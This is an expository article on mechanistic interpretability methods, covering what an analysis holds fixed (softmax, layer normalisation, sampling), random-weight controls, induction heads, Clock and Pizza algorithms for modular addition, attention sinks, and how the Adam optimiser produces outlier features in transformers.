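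Anthropic's follow-up, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), adds this step back to the analysis. If we write the query and the key as sums of features, their score is a sum over pairs of one query feature and one key feature. In the example, nearly all of the score of 2 might come from the pair "this letter is R" and "the letter before was R". That is a good explanation of why the head attended to the T, and it is mostly about learned structure. Softmax remains the fixed rule that turns scores into shares. Each share also depends on the scores of the other positions, so explaining one score doesn't fully explain its share.

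Describing a network in terms of features also leaves something out. Researchers often find features with sparse autoencoders or similar tools, and Geiger and colleagues observe that in practice a sparse autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly. An analyst can add the reconstruction error back as an unexplained term or drop it and accept a slightly different network, and readers need to know which.

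### Layer normalisation as a test case

Layer normalisation has no content of its own to interpret, so it is an obvious thing to take as given, as Elhage and colleagues did. But its scale factor varies with the prompt, and whether it is safe to hold that factor fixed depends on what is being explained.

In a simple example, the stream has four dimensions and holds (3, 1, −1, −3) just before the final normalisation. One head supplied (2, 2, −2, −2) of this. The network's score for T is the first normalised entry minus the last. The stream's entries have mean 0 and standard deviation √5, or about 2.24, so the score is 6 / 2.24 = 2.68.

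Removing the head leaves (1, −1, 1, −1), which has a standard deviation of 1. The score is now 2, so it has fallen by 0.68. If the researcher had frozen the scale factor at 2.24, the score would have been 2 / 2.24 = 0.89, a fall of 1.79. Normalisation has made up for about 60 per cent of the loss, just by dividing what remained by a smaller number. (A real stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and removing one head usually changes its standard deviation far less.)

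*Self-repair* is a network's partial compensation for the removal of one of its parts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that some of it is due to layer normalisation, which divides activations by a measure of their scale. A researcher who takes the architecture as given may therefore wrongly attribute a network's recovery from an ablation to backup heads learned in training, when this division is responsible.

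In the example, the larger fall, 1.79, is how much the head contributed to the score with the scale held at its value on that prompt. The smaller fall, 0.68, is how much the score would fall if the head were ablated. An attribution graph gives the first kind of measurement, so readers can't rely on it to tell them what an ablation would do.

An explanation of why the network ranks T above K can leave out the final scale factor. Apart from any learned shifts, this factor divides every letter's score by the same positive number, so it can't change the ranking. It does affect the probabilities, since dividing every score by two brings the probabilities closer together. An explanation of why the network gives T a probability of 90 per cent therefore has to include it. The scale factors in earlier layers have to be included even when explaining the ranking, because they affect where heads attend.

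Another way to test a part assumed to be background is to remove it permanently. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni and colleagues (2025) removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 models, fine-tuning them so that they could still predict text nearly as well without it. This is strong evidence that trained models of this kind can work without layer normalisation. It is weaker evidence about the original GPT-2, because fine-tuning changed the weights and the new models may have found other ways to do what normalisation did. Removing normalisation from the original without fine-tuning would be a different experiment. A researcher who studies the modified model has less to freeze, but also has to show that her findings apply to the model people actually use.

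### An explanation that leaves nothing out

One way to avoid having to defend omissions is to give a complete trace of what the network computes on a given input, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the *straightforward explanation*. For the tiny network with inputs 5 and 3, this trace is the four equations with their numbers filled in. For a large language model, it would contain billions of multiplications.

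By the standards of *Evaluating Explanations*, the trace of a network's computation on an input is a valid mechanistic explanation, but not a good one. It is valid because it concerns the network itself, refers to things that really exist in it, goes from cause to effect without a gap, and makes checkable claims. It is even a formal proof that the network gives that output. It also has many explanatory virtues, including accuracy, precision and consistency. But *Evaluating Explanations* considers simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues, and the trace lacks all three. It treats each input separately, compresses nothing, appeals to no general principle and predicts nothing new. It is easy to vary because a small change to one weight would usually make no noticeable difference.

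Anyone who has the weights and the code can work out what the network will do with a new input by running it, which they could do without an explanation. Being able to make these predictions therefore doesn't make the trace more fruitful.

The aim is to explain a network in terms of the concepts it learned in training. The trace's lack of simplicity is a reason to compress the weights rather than leave out the architecture. Phuong and Hutter described a transformer in fewer than 50 lines, and deleting softmax from an explanation saves only one line, whereas a single curve-detecting circuit has about 50,000 parameters.

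*Evaluating Explanations* also suggests a more exact way to think about what an explanation takes as given. It measures an explanation's length relative to a *background theory*, meaning what the audience already accepts. If readers know how a transformer works, an explanation can mention softmax in a single word, and the formula adds nothing to its length. On this view, the architecture is background in the way that the rules of chess are background to an account of a game. The account depends on the rules throughout but doesn't need to state them unless the reader has never played chess or the players were using unusual rules.

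A method called *compact proofs* goes further and penalises explanations for what they leave out. Researchers turn an explanation into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some number. The crudest proof runs the network on every input, which gives the best possible bound but takes the most computation. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof with a bound that is almost as good. For the tiny network and whole numbers from 1 to 100, the crude proof takes 10,000 runs. The short one needs a single line of algebra: the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them, and a + b is the gap.

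That line depends on both the weights and the definition of ReLU. In general, such a proof must account for every step between the input and the output. If a researcher doesn't want to analyse the scale factor, she can prove that it always lies between, say, 0.9 and 1.1 and allow for the worst case, which weakens her bound. The amount by which the bound weakens measures the effect of treating the scale factor as background. Of the methods here, this one makes the effect of omissions clearest. Unfortunately, nobody yet knows how to apply it to much larger models without getting bounds too weak to be useful.

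### What happens after the last layer

Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow even the full trace to leave out what they call the *system*, the software that uses the network, because they consider only model-level explanations. At a minimum, this software picks a token from the network's probabilities, and it may also call tools or other models.

Suppose the network gives T a probability of 0.6, K 0.3 and M 0.1. A program that always takes the most likely letter will write T every time. A program that samples from these probabilities will write K three times in ten, or about two in ten if the temperature is lowered to one half. A program that samples five letters and keeps K if any of them is K will write K about 83 per cent of the time. The network is the same in all four systems, so a model-level explanation can account for K's probability of 0.3 but not for why the last system writes K so often.

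*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges that "only systems behave", and predicts that model-level explanations will fall short where a system calls a model many times in a loop or lets several models interact. It also describes the field's focus on models as a historical accident. Its definition sets out which explanations count as mechanistic interpretability, and is not evidence that sampling is unimportant. The results of tests of what a system can do usually depend on the prompting and tools as well as the network, so an explanation of those results has to include them or show that they made no difference.

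### Stating what the analysis held fixed

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* quotes a remark that nobody can interpret a network as such, only interpret it "at a given scale of precision", and adds that researchers have to say how they measure precision too. The same goes for everything else they hold fixed. Most of these choices take one sentence each to report. For an invented study of the two-layer network, the statement might read:

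The study explains why one network, trained with one seed, ranks T first after K R T M K R but not after K P T M K R. The researchers changed only the outputs of attention heads. They kept the weights, number of layers, mask and softmax fixed, so the results don't show whether a different design or another training run would lead to the same behaviour. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average over 1,000 prompts in which no pair of letters repeats, then repeated each test with outputs from single prompts. The third head in the second layer mattered in both tests. The first head mattered in only one, and they draw no conclusion about it. Attention and normalisation could respond freely to each removal, but the researchers froze both when they drew the attribution graph. The graph shows what the third head copies but not why that head attends to the earlier T. The researchers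 measured which letter ranked first, not its probability or sampled text. Their description of the circuit agreed with the network on 96 per cent of 5,000 patches between randomly chosen prompts.

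## Testing what the architecture contributes

An analysis that holds softmax fixed can't show what softmax contributes. Researchers mostly use two procedures to find out what an architecture contributes. The first, called a *random-weight control*, is to keep the architecture, replace the learned weights with random numbers and repeat the analysis. The second is to change the architecture, train a new network and look for differences.

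A random-weight control changes only the weights, so it tests whether a finding depends on what the network learned. To test whether another design would have led to a different result, researchers can retrain with a new architecture, which changes the weights as well.

### Where random-weight controls come from

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed the control for *saliency maps*, pictures that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how fast a score, such as the one for "bird", would change if each pixel changed slightly. They randomised the weights of a trained classifier, Inception v3, in 17 stages from the output back to the input, and redrew the maps at each stage. A map that depends on what the classifier learned should change a great deal.

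The plain gradient maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, stayed the same even when every weight was random. With a third method, integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against "bird", soon had no correlation with the originals. Someone judging by eye would have missed this change. Some of the maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model.

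An untrained network can produce a plausible map. Suppose a row of six pixels has brightness 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1. A filter slides along the row, multiplies each pixel by 1 and the next by −2, and adds the two products. The five results are −5, −5, 3, −1 and −1. ReLU sets all of them to zero except the 3, so the network's total output depends only on the third and fourth pixels, which are the two sides of the edge. The gradient map therefore highlights the edge, although nobody trained the filter. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a one-layer convolutional network in a similar way and concluded that its convolutional structure was responsible for the edges.

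They would still allow such maps for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough, because an explanation that ignores the weights may contain information about the architecture. The maps do not help in debugging a particular trained model.

Whether a method passes the control can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) trained models on images that contained several objects, such as a shape and a digit, to classify them by one object or the other. Guided Backpropagation passed on this task, as its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from a random network's maps. When a photograph contains only a bird, a method that merely finds objects and one that explains the decision may highlight the same pixels. A researcher who reports that a method failed the control should therefore say which inputs it failed on.

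### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap and colleagues brought the control to language models and used it to test sparse autoencoders, or SAEs. An SAE is a small network that researchers train on another network's activations. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

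Each entry of z is a *latent*. If a latent is active mainly on text about security, for example, researchers may conclude that the network has a security feature. An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually ask a language model to describe each one. An *auto-interpretability* score measures how well a language model can use the description to recognise where the latent is active.

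In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), the networks were Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The experiment compared five versions of each:

| Version | Layers | Token vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | Starting weights | Starting weights |
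| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | Random, with the trained vectors' mean and variance |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | Learned |
| Control | Learned | New random noise each time a token appears |

For each version and layer they studied, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE with 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has entries, and scored 100 of the latents. In many settings, the trained and random networks received similar scores, while the control scored close to chance. SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks about equally well. The random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random versions was smaller for the largest model.

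The latents were less alike. In the random networks, they tended to respond to a single word, such as "small" or "papers". This makes sense because even an untrained network starts with the same vector every time a given word appears. The control removes that consistency, which would explain why its scores dropped sharply. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to many different words and still matched their descriptions.

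The re-randomised networks are only partly random, because their weights have the same scale as those of the trained networks. The step-0 networks, which are untrained, resembled the trained networks less closely, especially in the larger models. Some of the re-randomised networks' resemblance to the trained ones may therefore come from the weight scale acquired in training.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the SAE instead. For example, they fixed the directions d₁, d₂ and so on at random, or let them move only slightly from random starting points. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of making precise edits to the model, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the SAE found the network's real features,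 even when the network is trained.

### What a finding that survives random weights shows

Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of latents from a trained network get a good auto-interpretability score, as do 85 per cent from a random one. A researcher chooses one of the networks by coin toss, picks one of its latents and finds that it scores well. The probability that the latent came from the trained network rises from 50 per cent to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85), or about 51 per cent, so the score is hardly evidence of learning.

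This is why we can't attribute a finding to learned structure in general if it also appears in a network with random weights. The trained and random networks both have easily described latents, so there is no difference in whether they have them for learning to explain.

Training clearly added something that the score doesn't measure, because Heap and colleagues' random networks were very bad at predicting text. An average score can also hide differences between networks. If every latent in the random network responds to a single word, while in the trained network 60 per cent do and the rest respond to more abstract patterns, the two averages could still be the same.

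Even the property that the trained and random-weight networks share could have different sources. Random weights are enough to produce it in the random-weight network, but in the trained network, learned weights may have replaced whatever random weights would have supplied. A random-weight control can therefore miss the contribution of learning, just as an ablation can miss a head's contribution when a backup takes over.

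The control doesn't show that the architecture is responsible either. The trained and random networks also share a vocabulary, the input text, the SAE's training method and the language model that writes the descriptions. Heap and colleagues suggest that text may already have the sparse structure SAEs are designed to find, since most words are rare, and that random layers preserve or even sharpen it. Their small-scale tests gave some support to both possibilities. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with another architecture to tell whether the transformer architecture in particular is responsible.

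### Training only the embeddings

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the attention and feed-forward layers at their random starting values. They trained only the *embeddings* (the input vectors for tokens and positions) and the matrix that turns the final vector into output scores. If such a network learns a task, its random layers must already be able to do the middle part of the computation.

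The experiments tested two-layer transformers on four algorithmic tasks. In one task, which is close to the pattern-completing example, the network is given "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b" and has to answer "2". The table gives median accuracy over ten runs, and width means the length of the vectors in the residual stream.

| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 |
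|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% |
| Finding the value after a marker | 100% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 100% |
| Checking that brackets balance | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

On the marker task, the wide random network also developed attention patterns like those of induction heads. Each value attended to its marker in the first layer, and the final "b" attended to the 2 in the second. Such a pattern therefore doesn't by itself show that training built it into the attention layers.

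Zhong and Andreas explain this by saying that a wide random network contains many possible computations, and training the embeddings steers the activations into a small subspace where one of those computations does the task. The effect seems to depend partly on the architecture. A fully trained LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, scored only 53 per cent on ten-digit addition.

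The random layers did much worse when the task required storing a lot of information. When memorising arbitrary pairs, the network with random layers learned 4.5 per cent of them, compared with 80.5 per cent for a fully trained network of the same width. On simple children's stories, the best random network had a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for a fully trained network. A fully trained network one sixteenth as wide as the random one had about the same loss as it did.

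These results show that a transformer can do some algorithmic tasks when its layers are untrained, but not that it can do them without any learned structure. For modular addition, the trained embeddings arranged the numbers in a circle, just as they do in fully trained networks. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output matrix, accuracy on new sums was 0.4 per cent. The results also don't establish whether fully trained networks use the same computations.

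### Induction heads and the altered keys

None of these controls can show what would have happened with a different architecture. Finding out requires training a model that has one, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) did in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is one measure of *in-context learning*. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss), at the same time as induction heads formed. One-layer models never formed induction heads and showed little of this improvement.

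One-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many ways, so Olsson and colleagues considered this weak evidence. They looked for a smaller change that would make induction heads possible in a single layer. In an ordinary one-layer transformer that reads K R T M K R, the T's key contains no information about the R before it. They therefore mixed each key with the key before it:

new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

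Here kⱼ is the key at position j, and σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1. Each head has its own α, which training adjusts along with the weights.

Suppose the final R's query gives a score of 4 to a key for R and 0 to every other key. In an ordinary one-layer network, both Rs score 4 and the T scores 0, so the T gets about 1 per cent of the attention. If σ(α) is 0.1, the T's new key is nine tenths the key for R, so the T scores 3.6 and each R scores only 0.4. The T then gets about 86 per cent of the attention, and the head can copy it. After K P T M K R, the T's new key comes mostly from P, so the T scores 0 and the head doesn't favour it.

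With the altered keys, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than without them. Here the architecture permits the behaviour but doesn't force it, because the head becomes an ordinary head if training sets σ(α) close to 1. Training still has to produce queries and keys that match and values worth copying.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied how long an induction head takes to emerge in a simplified transformer whose architecture makes one possible. They found that the time grew with the square of the input's length.

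Olsson and colleagues had noted that the abrupt improvement might mark the point at which a model learns to use its layers together in general, with induction heads as only one result. But a one-layer model with the altered keys also improved, which counts against the idea that combining layers is what matters.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates this experiment as only weak evidence about large models. The experiment suggests that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement in in-context learning, but large models may have other mechanisms as well.

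### Two ways to add on a clock face

Architecture can also affect how a network does a task that several architectures can learn. The best-known example is modular addition, or addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do it with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks usually placed the numbers around circles but used the circles in different ways.

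With 12 numbers spaced evenly around a circle, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The *Clock* algorithm adds the angles to get 420, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, the position of 2. The *Pizza* algorithm takes the midpoint between 8 and 6, which is at 210 degrees, and doubling that angle also gives 420. The midpoint lies inside the circle, at 0.87 of the distance from the centre to the edge. For 1 + 7, the two numbers are on opposite sides, so the midpoint is the centre. The centre has no direction, so the Pizza algorithm can't find the answer from this circle.

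If a and b are the numbers to add, c is a possible answer and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for c are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b) / 2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza's score for the right answer depend on how far apart a and b are. The score is 0.87 for 8 + 6 and 0 for 1 + 7.

Zhong and colleagues compared a network with standard attention to one with constant attention, which gives each position the same weight whatever the input. They expected the difference to matter because the Clock has to multiply the two inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza needs only an absolute value, which ReLU layers can compute easily.

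Both networks learned the task, but they differed on two measures. *Distance irrelevance* ranges from 0, if the right answer's score depends entirely on the gap between a and b, to 1, if the gap has no effect. It was 0.85 with standard attention and 0.17 with constant attention. *Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly the scores respond to small changes in the vectors for a and b. It was 33 per cent with standard attention and 99 per cent with constant attention. Both measures suggest that the constant-attention network used the Pizza algorithm rather than Clock, whose formula implies asymmetric gradients.

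Keeping a single circle in the constant-attention network made the algorithm easier to see. The Pizza formula then explained 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula. The network got 33 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle can be closer together on another.

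Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention between these two designs, along with the width of the network, and found sharp transitions between the algorithms. Here the architecture helps determine which algorithm the network learns, but different starting weights could also lead to a different one.

### Whether they are really different algorithms

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm at a more abstract level. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us replace one calculation with several smaller ones. For example, we can find 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock from its remainders alone. The sum leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4, and the only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders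 is 2.

This method can't work exactly for a prime number such as 59, which has no smaller factors except 1, but McCracken and colleagues argue that networks approximate it. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together when counting around the circle in steps of a certain size. Neurons with different step sizes respond to different groups, and the right answer is where the groups overlap. When McCracken and colleagues relabelled the numbers to account for the step size, neurons from Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention looked much the same.

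They compare this to two programs that follow the same abstract search procedure, one using a list and the other a queue. They accept that the networks' circuits may be very different in detail.

So the two papers largely agree about the networks but disagree about what should count as an algorithm. We can explain how networks in general get these sums right without mentioning the Clock or the Pizza. But to explain why one network gives the right answer a lower score when the two numbers are nearly opposite on a circle, we need the Pizza's extra factor and the constant attention that favoured the Pizza. The architecture selects which circuit the network learns, even if every architecture leads to the same abstract algorithm.

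McCracken and colleagues also found an effect of architecture at their own level of description. A network with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings learns about half as many frequencies as there are numbers (29 for 59 numbers), where each frequency corresponds to one way of stepping around the circle. Adding another layer or trained embeddings sharply reduces the number of frequencies. Their theorem implies that with 59 numbers, ten frequencies chosen at random have at least an even chance of putting the right answer ahead of every other by more than half the maximum score. With 590 numbers, only sixteen frequencies are enough to give the same guarantee.

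The network with random layers fits neither description neatly. Zhong and Andreas measured its distance irrelevance at 0.88 and called it Clock-like. But its gradient symmetricity was also 0.88, much higher than the 0.33 of the standard-attention network in the earlier study. By that study's reasoning, such symmetric gradients count against a pure Clock, so sorting every network into one of two algorithms may be too simple.

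### Attention sinks

An *attention sink* is a token, usually the first in the text, that many heads attend to heavily although it seems irrelevant to their computation. A common explanation is that softmax forces each head's attention weights to add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to contribute still has to attend to something.

For example, suppose a pattern-completing head reads 100 positions and finds no match. If every score is 0, each position gets 1 per cent of the attention, and the head adds the average of 100 irrelevant vectors to the stream. The head could avoid this by giving the first token a score of 7, so that it gets about 92 per cent of the attention, and making that token's value vector close to zero. A sigmoid function would instead turn each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. The head could then give every position a score of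 −7, the weights would add up to about 0.09, and it would need no sink.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), by Gu and colleagues, tested how the attention function affects attention sinks by training models with different functions. The sink rate is the percentage of heads whose attention to the first token exceeds a set threshold. One of the functions, "ELU plus one", always has a positive output, like the exponential in softmax.

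| Attention function | Divided by the sum, so the weights add up to one | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| ELU plus one | No | 0.80% | 3.69 |
| Unchanged scores | No | 0.00% | 3.99 |

The two sigmoid rows are the most informative because they differ only in whether the model divides the weights by their sum. Dividing raised the sink rate from under 1 per cent to 30 per cent and barely affected the loss. This suggests the sinks come from forcing the weights to add up to one, rather than from softmax's exponential function. The last row is less useful because that model also predicted text noticeably worse. The normalised version of ELU plus one would have given a second clean comparison, but its training failed.

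In models without normalisation, a head's attention weights don't add up to a fixed total, so Gu and colleagues had to measure these rates with substitute scores. The difference between 0.44 and 30 per cent is probably too large for the change in scores to explain.

Other experiments also found that attention concentrates less on a single token without softmax. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, on a task where a head should act only when a trigger token appears, a softmax model can't achieve a low loss without a strong sink. In its experiment, a one-layer softmax model put nearly all its attention on the first token wherever there was no trigger. The same model with ReLU in place of softmax did about as well and put almost none there. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) compared a softmax and a sigmoid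 language model, each with seven billion parameters and trained with the same hyperparameters and computing budget. Heads in the softmax model concentrated much more of their attention on a single token.

Here the architecture comes closest to producing the effect, but softmax does so only in combination with other parts of the design. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), by Qiu and colleagues, kept softmax and added a gate, a learned multiplier that can shrink a head's output towards zero depending on the current token. The resulting models, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, had no attention sink. A gated head doesn't need one because it can output almost nothing whatever its attention shares are. The proof doesn't conflict with this, since it covers softmax attention without a gate.

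Smaller changes have smaller effects. One variant adds 1 to the sum that softmax divides by, so the attention shares can add up to less than one. In a comparison in *Softpick* (2025), this roughly halved the sink rate. Softmax attention therefore leads to sinks when heads have no other easy way to contribute nothing.

Attention sinks also show that a random-weight control can mislead us about the architecture's role. Training creates the sink, but it does so because of how the architecture calculates attention. Starting weights are usually small, so an untrained head gives every token a similar score and spreads its attention almost evenly. A random-weight control would therefore probably show no sink, and we might wrongly conclude that sinks have nothing to do with the architecture.

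### Whether a retrained network can explain the original

A natural objection is that a retrained network is a different system. Every weight may change when Gu and colleagues replace softmax and train a new model, so even if the new model has no sinks, this doesn't show what softmax does in the original.

The objection is weak if the question is about a kind of network. Someone who asks why language models with softmax develop attention sinks, when similar models without it don't, is comparing networks, so the retrained models are the right evidence. The objection is stronger if the question is why one existing network gave a particular output, because the retrained network may have learned another way to do the same thing.

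In an invented example, a network with softmax completes 90 per cent of patterns. When an engineer replaces softmax with a sigmoid without changing the weights, the network completes 5 per cent. When she trains a new network with the sigmoid from the start, it completes 88 per cent. The drop to 5 per cent shows that the original weights rely on softmax, while the new network's result shows that the task doesn't require it. An explanation of the original network should still include softmax.

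Conversely, a feature of the architecture might matter for training but much less afterwards. Layer normalisation may be an example, since GPT-2 models can do without it after some fine-tuning. If a network trained without a feature performs badly, this may only show that the feature helped the optimiser find good weights.

Researchers can connect a retraining experiment to the original network by intervening on the original as well. Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small models after training, and in models with only attention layers, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. The altered keys show what an architecture needs for this ability to develop, and the ablations show that these particular networks depend on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, so the objection remains stronger there.

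Keeping the change to the architecture small also helps. The altered keys add one number per head, whereas a second layer adds many thousands of weights. Researchers should check that the new network performs about as well as the original, and examine its internals as well as its outputs. Zhong and colleagues' two networks both learned modular addition, so comparing only their accuracy would have missed the effect of constant attention.

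A claim about one head needs a test on that head. Suppose a researcher thinks that a head in an existing model attends to the first token only because softmax forces it to attend to something. She can take a prompt where the head seems to have no useful role and set its attention weight on the first token to zero, once leaving the other weights unchanged and once scaling them up until they add up to one. If the prediction stays the same in the first case and gets worse in the second, attending to the first token was probably keeping the head from affecting the output. She gets this evidence without training a new network.

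## Testing what the training setup contributes

Two networks with the same architecture can work differently because they were trained differently. To find out what one element of the training setup contributes, researchers hold the architecture fixed, change that element, train several networks under each condition and compare what the networks learned. In the formula weights = T(architecture, data, objective, optimiser, seed), they change one of the last four terms. As with changes of architecture, the results apply mainly to kinds of network, and only indirectly to a particular network that is already trained.

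### How many networks to train

Training one network per condition isn't enough. Suppose that 60 per cent of seeds produce a network that completes patterns with induction heads, the rest produce one that uses another method, and these proportions are the same for two optimisers. A researcher who trains one network with each optimiser has a 48 per cent chance of getting two networks that use different methods (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). She might then attribute the difference to the optimiser when it came from the seed.

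Now suppose she trains more networks, half with each optimiser, and all of those trained with the first use induction heads while none of those trained with the second do. A split this clean would occur by chance one time in ten with three networks per optimiser, and one time in 126 with five. She can make the comparison more precise by using the same seeds for both optimisers, so that each pair of networks has the same starting weights and data order.

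Changing only one element of the training setup is hard. A learning rate that suits one optimiser can ruin training with another, so researchers usually have to tune it separately for each to compare them fairly. They also have to decide when to stop training, because one network may have learned less than the other after the same number of steps, and training both to the same loss may take far more steps for one of them.

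A researcher should also check that the element of the setup she meant to vary really changed. PolyPythia is a set of small language models for studying the effects of seeds, and some of its models were supposed to differ only in their starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo found that these models had not used different seeds for their weights, and trained two new ones (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026). Anyone who relied on the released models could have concluded that starting weights hardly matter, even though those weights had not been varied.

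### Why a few coordinates are so large

In trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream hold values up to 20 times larger than any others. The optimiser seems to cause this strange pattern, though the optimiser is easy to overlook because it plays no part once training ends.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, asked why individual coordinates of the residual stream should stand out. Rotating the stream and the matrices connected to it hardly affects a transformer's behaviour, so the architecture does little to align features with particular coordinates. A feature that points in a random direction should be spread thinly over all the coordinates.

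They measured how far the stream departs from this expectation with *kurtosis*:

kurtosis = average of (x − m)⁴ / [average of (x − m)²]²

Here x runs over the entries of one activation vector, and m is their mean. Entries that follow a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3, and a few extreme entries raise it sharply. For example, a vector with fifty entries of 1 and fifty of −1 has a kurtosis of 1. Adding one entry of 20 and one of −20 raises it to about 40.

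Elhage and colleagues found that activations in a model with 200 million parameters had a kurtosis far above 3. When they randomly rotated the coordinates, the kurtosis of the same activations was almost exactly 3. The high kurtosis therefore depended on the model's original coordinates, so something in the model or its training must have favoured them.

Layer normalisation was one possible cause of the outliers. But a model trained with a version that doesn't subtract the mean or learn a separate scale for each coordinate had outliers at least as extreme. Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which might make it useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating a finished model barely affected its loss. A model trained with each layer reading and writing the residual stream through its own random rotation also performed as well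 as the ordinary model, and the kurtosis of its stream was almost exactly 3.

That left Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, which adjusts the size of each weight's step according to that weight's past gradients. Unlike plain gradient descent, often called SGD, Adam takes steps whose direction depends on the coordinates used to describe the weights. Suppose a network has two weights and the gradient is (3, 4). SGD changes the weights in the proportion 3 to 4. On its first step, Adam divides each gradient by its own size, so it changes both weights equally. If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient is (5, 0), SGD takes the same step as before, but Adam now moves only along the first new axis, which is a different direction from its earlier step.

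Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, because they had reached that explanation by elimination. Caples and Neuhaus tested it directly in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD. The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell-curve value with Adam and stayed close to that value with SGD. They compared the models at equal loss, which took SGD about 16 times as many steps. The extra training is unlikely to explain the difference, because it would have to remove the outliers, and in the Adam model they grew as training went on.

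*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) avoided this problem by using a simpler image classifier, which SGD could train as quickly as Adam. Adam again produced larger outliers. Normalisation layers also tended to raise the kurtosis, regardless of the optimiser.

### The optimiser and the architecture together

The best evidence about how the optimiser combines with other choices comes from Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*. They trained 130-million-parameter GPT-2-style models with several optimisers, including their own OrthoAdam. OrthoAdam applies a random rotation to the gradients, uses Adam's rule in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back, so unlike Adam it doesn't favour the coordinates of the weights.

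With one choice of architecture, the kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 5 with SGD and momentum (which averages recent gradients), and 3 with OrthoAdam. SGD needed eight times as much training, but OrthoAdam needed no more than Adam and predicted text about as well. This looks like a clear case against Adam. But changing the normalisation layer gave a different result:

| Normalisation | Kurtosis with Adam | Kurtosis with OrthoAdam |
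|---|---|---|
| One learned scale for the whole vector | 140 | 3 |
| A learned scale for each coordinate, no mean subtracted | 230 | 381 |
| Standard layer normalisation | 245 | 188 |

All six models used softmax-1, a variant of softmax that adds 1 to the denominator. Kaul and colleagues report only one figure for each combination, so the gap between 245 and 188 might come from the random seed, though the gap between 140 and 3 is much harder to explain by the seed.

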